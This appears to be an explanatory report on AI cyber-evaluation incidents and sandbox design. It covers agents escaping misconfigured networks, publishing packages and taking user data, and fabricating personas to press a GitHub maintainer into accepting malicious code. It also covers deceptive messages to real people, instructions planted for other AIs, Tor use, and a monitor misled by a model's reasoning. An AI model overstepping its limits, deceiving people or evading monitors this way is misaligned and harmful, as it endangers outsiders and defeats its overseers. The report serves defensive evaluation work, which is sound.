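| Agent's sandbox | The task's target | Succeeds |
| Agent's sandbox | PyPI's download hosts | Succeeds |
| Agent's sandbox | PyPI's upload host | Fails |
| Agent's sandbox | A public website, by name and by numeric address | Fails |
| The task's target | The same website | Fails |
| Any machine or service that the task's credentials open | The same website | Fails |

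Checks run only from the agent's sandbox could have found the direct connection that Opus 4.7 used, but only the checks in the last two rows could have found the routes through other machines.

The evaluator also needs to compare the active rules with the rules everyone believes are active. In Anthropic's case, the prompt matched the intended policy, but neither matched the actual network. Irregular plans to document each test's setup more clearly and agree on it with its customers. This is particularly useful when setups vary, and Irregular argues that some realistic tests need controlled internet access. The two companies could prevent a mismatch by exporting the active rules and both approving that file.

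When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it also found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Irregular also says that evaluators should compare the fictional names in a test with real domains before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Names that end in `.example` or `.test` avoid this problem because internet standards reserve them for such purposes, but they make the simulation less realistic.

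Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length, since a short trial could miss a rare way out. If there is a second sandbox, the evaluator should check for traffic arriving at its boundary, since the outer sandbox could otherwise hide a fault in the inner one.

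Outsiders could also check these controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems and staff similar to an employee's. Among other things, they would test whether agents can bypass their restrictions. The fault in the Irregular incidents was at a contractor, so an assessment confined to the developer's own systems would have missed it.

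### Monitoring during a run

Connection tests can miss a route or go out of date during a long run. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor receives a description of the permitted scope, and it alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes outside that scope.

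Irregular considers this difficult because hacking tests constantly produce suspicious traffic. Its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary security tools would flag most of the permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones. But a test that is supposed to be offline can use a much simpler rule, which treats any successful connection to a public address other than the model API as a fault, whether or not it looks like an attack.

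In the Mythos 5 incident, an alert on the first such connection could have come long before the harm. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at around the 1,400th. There was less time in the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, where the model found the real company at around action 1,816 and began downloading user data about 25 actions later. A person reading alerts might not have reacted quickly enough, so the monitor should be able to end a run by itself.

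A model's reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated led the monitor to the same false conclusion. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

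But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's case, the same monitor would have raised an alarm only because the model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. An evaluator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a sandbox. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The new monitors reliably caught the behavior when Anthropic tested them on the incidents.

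### Boundaries in the prompt

Anthropic now tells evaluators to state network boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access." If someone has misconfigured the network, the factual statement is false, and the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are simulated. The instruction remains valid and gives a model that finds an open connection a reason to stop.

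The prompt should also name the permitted targets and actions. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The Opus 4.7 replays give this some support, because a prohibition from the operator stopped every attack in them.

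An instruction may lose its influence as a run continues. Anthropic inserted a reminder near the harmful actions in the Mythos 5 transcript that limited the model to the systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The model was already committed to its plan when the reminder appeared, so a boundary stated at the start might work better than these figures suggest. A harness could also repeat the boundary at intervals, or whenever the proxy refuses a connection.

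## UK AI Security Institute: internet access left open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access in its cyber tests, whereas Irregular's tests were online by mistake. In late July 2026, some of the AISI agents used that access to target real people. AISI's reasons for allowing open access make up much of the case against strict egress limits.

### The case for an open network

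UK AISI wants to know what a model could do for an attacker. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, says it left the internet connection open because agents needed to download tools for their tasks and a capable human attacker would also have internet access. UK AISI also switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The report describes both the open connection and the disabled classifiers as common practice in frontier evaluations, although UK AISI's evaluations outside the cyber ranges already had fine-grained network controls.

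Irregular similarly argues that real attackers rely on the internet, so a simulated attack without it is less realistic and less useful for reducing misuse after a model's release.

A sealed test can underestimate a model. The agent can't look up how an unfamiliar product works, read about a vulnerability that became public after its training ended, or download other tools if those on its machine fail. It also can't use the outside servers, online accounts and messages to employees that many real attacks depend on. A developer that relies on the resulting low score may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. An open network can inflate the score instead, because the agent may find a published solution, but that error at least makes the developer more cautious.

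UK AISI gives no figure for how much internet access raises scores. The newest models may depend on it less if they can write missing tools instead of downloading them. In a test published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a hardened simulation of a company's network, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started on a machine running Kali Linux, a system that comes with hacking tools, and built or repaired their own tools as they went.

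An open network can also reveal how a model treats real people. UK AISI says the July incident was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. However, the people the agents targeted had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Simulations can reveal some of the same behaviour. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they use) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

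### Ten runs out of 122

The July evaluation compared a new cyber range (a simulated network for hacking tests) with an existing one. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the test's scope.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
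| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in 12 UK AISI runs went out of scope, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review of its own tests. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's review counted only break-ins across many kinds of test, while UK AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts and used only two ranges.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. According to a diagram from UK AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent began by searching GitHub for keywords from the task's setting. It found an unrelated open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems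 to follow.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GitHub connected separate runs, much as the package service had at OpenAI. Agents with open internet access can reach many such shared services, so giving each run its own sandbox does not keep the runs independent.

UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and according to the diagram, the agent briefly had access to that environment. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents.

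No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack UK AISI's systems. The virtual machines protected the institute, but outsiders had no comparable barrier. The lack of any network sandboxing surprised Willison most. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given that the classifiers were also off.

### How UK AISI noticed

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. After its own decisive alert, OpenAI had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping its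 runs.

The hour is measured from the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The main attack alone lasted 34.5 hours on the diagram's timeline. The alert came from general security monitoring, because UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, which it did because of restrictions on GitHub. Ordinary connections to GitHub would have looked much like the tool downloads that UK AISI meant to allow. Under a default-deny policy, the proxy would have refused the connection to Tor, and an alert on refusals could have flagged the attempt.

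### Why the agents went out of scope

UK AISI explains that the agents were trying to solve a difficult range and kept looking for another way in. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so fixing the prompts would not have been enough.

UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Its findings on cheating, including the previously mentioned attacks outside the target, appeared on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action.

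The agents also had no instructions about what they must not do with the internet, or that they must not deceive people. UK AISI says it was previously unclear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Later experiments suggest that telling the model its target was real would not have stopped the attack. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the attack and let it continue. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that the attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model could agree that the attack would be harmful and then carry it out.

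A prohibition might have worked better, as it did in Anthropic's replays of earlier incidents, but evaluators also need controls that work if the model ignores the prohibition. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The choice of model mattered too. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the July run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. An evaluator who had tested only one of those three might have wrongly concluded that the open network was safe.

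### What UK AISI changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has made all three, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

In August, UK AISI said it was building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and it now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A second change is real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside an evaluation's scope.

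The third concerns evaluation design. UK AISI now assumes that a capable model may go beyond its task, and it wants evaluators to limit in advance what the model could affect. To address the faulty prompts, it also planned checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. The network controls address the runs in which the prompt was correct.

UK AISI describes this work as a first phase, after which it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluation activity. It also promised to search past evaluations for similar behaviour, and by early August it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently.

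The ranges also need checking, because network errors inside a simulation can distort scores. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The fault made the test easier but exposed no outsiders.

### Between sealed and open

UK AISI's two reasons for allowing internet access require different permissions. Downloading a tool only requires reading from a known site. Imitating a real attacker may also require creating accounts, sending messages and uploading files, and the attack on the GitHub project depended on all three. An evaluator can allow downloads from known sites without allowing these other actions.

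Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* discusses a proposal by Ava Callegari to widen access in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks and targets, then permit authorised destinations with decoy data. They would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes an open letter with 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet as the initial default. For models that stay connected, they want permissions to reflect how hard the models' behaviour is to predict. UK AISI's new requirement to justify internet access is fairly close to this position.

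The evaluator preloads the sandbox with a standard set of hacking tools and documentation, then disconnects the sandbox and its targets from the internet. The agent still starts with a realistic kit and can attack everything in the simulated network, but it can't get recent information or any tool the evaluator did not anticipate.

The simulation may also be simpler than a real company. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), yet it had no real users and none of the cloud login services that most organisations use. An evaluator could add a private code-hosting site with simulated maintainers, so that an agent could try to deceive them without involving a real person. The remaining risk is that a flaw or a forgotten connection lets the agent out.

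An agent with read-only access to package registries alone can choose its own libraries, but it can't get some hacking tools that are available only from code-hosting sites. Allowing all traffic to GitHub would have permitted much of the July activity. A decrypting proxy can let an agent copy a repository while blocking new accounts, comments and code submissions. METR's proxy blocks pushes in this way.

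The agent may still download a published answer or misuse a package proxy that has its own internet connection. The limits can also fail. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a sandbox based on UK AISI's testing framework and copied answers from GitHub.

**Recorded or cached web content.** The evaluator saves web pages before the test and serves the copies from an internal server. FutureSim's news archive and OpenAI's offline web follow the same principle. The agent can search the saved pages, read manuals and research a target much as an attacker would, but it can't post anything to the original sites. The evaluator can also remove published solutions from the copies.

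Saved pages go out of date, and most functions that need a live server, such as logging in, stop working. The evaluator also has to guess which pages the agent will need. A person can solve the task online and record each page they open, but an agent that takes a different approach will find pages missing. Fetching those pages from the live web would reopen a route to the internet, so the evaluator needs to block internet access, including DNS, from the server that hosts the saved pages.

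Supervised live access keeps the evaluation most realistic, because the agent can use current information and real services. A person can't approve every request, since the median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. It would be more practical to allow most reading automatically and hold account creation, messages and uploads until a person approves them. Waiting for approval would lengthen the runs, and a reviewer could still approve a harmful request that looked ordinary.

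Reading also carries risk. In an April 2026 experiment, UK AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. The agent worked out the institute's name and an operator's identity. UK AISI warned that agents could include sensitive information in requests to permitted outside services.

The table shows how each of the four options would handle actions that a real attacker might take, assuming that the controls work as intended and that the supervised option holds every submission for approval.

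| The agent tries to | Preloaded tools | Packages only | Cached web | Supervised live access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a tool that is not on its machine | Must write it | Possible if a registry has it | Possible if the collection has it | Possible |
| Read about a new vulnerability | Blocked | Mostly blocked | Possible if the collection is recent | Possible |
| Create an account on a real site | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Needs approval |
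| Send a message to a real person | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Needs approval |
| Leave a note for an agent in another run | Blocked | Possible through a shared package proxy | Possible through a shared server | Needs approval on public sites |

An evaluator who worries that a closed network hides a model's ability could measure the effect by giving most runs preloaded tools and cached pages, and a few runs on the same range supervised live internet access. If the live runs do no better, the evaluator has little reason to open the network for the rest. If they do much better, the evaluator can use the transcripts to identify which pages or tools made the difference and add them to the closed version.
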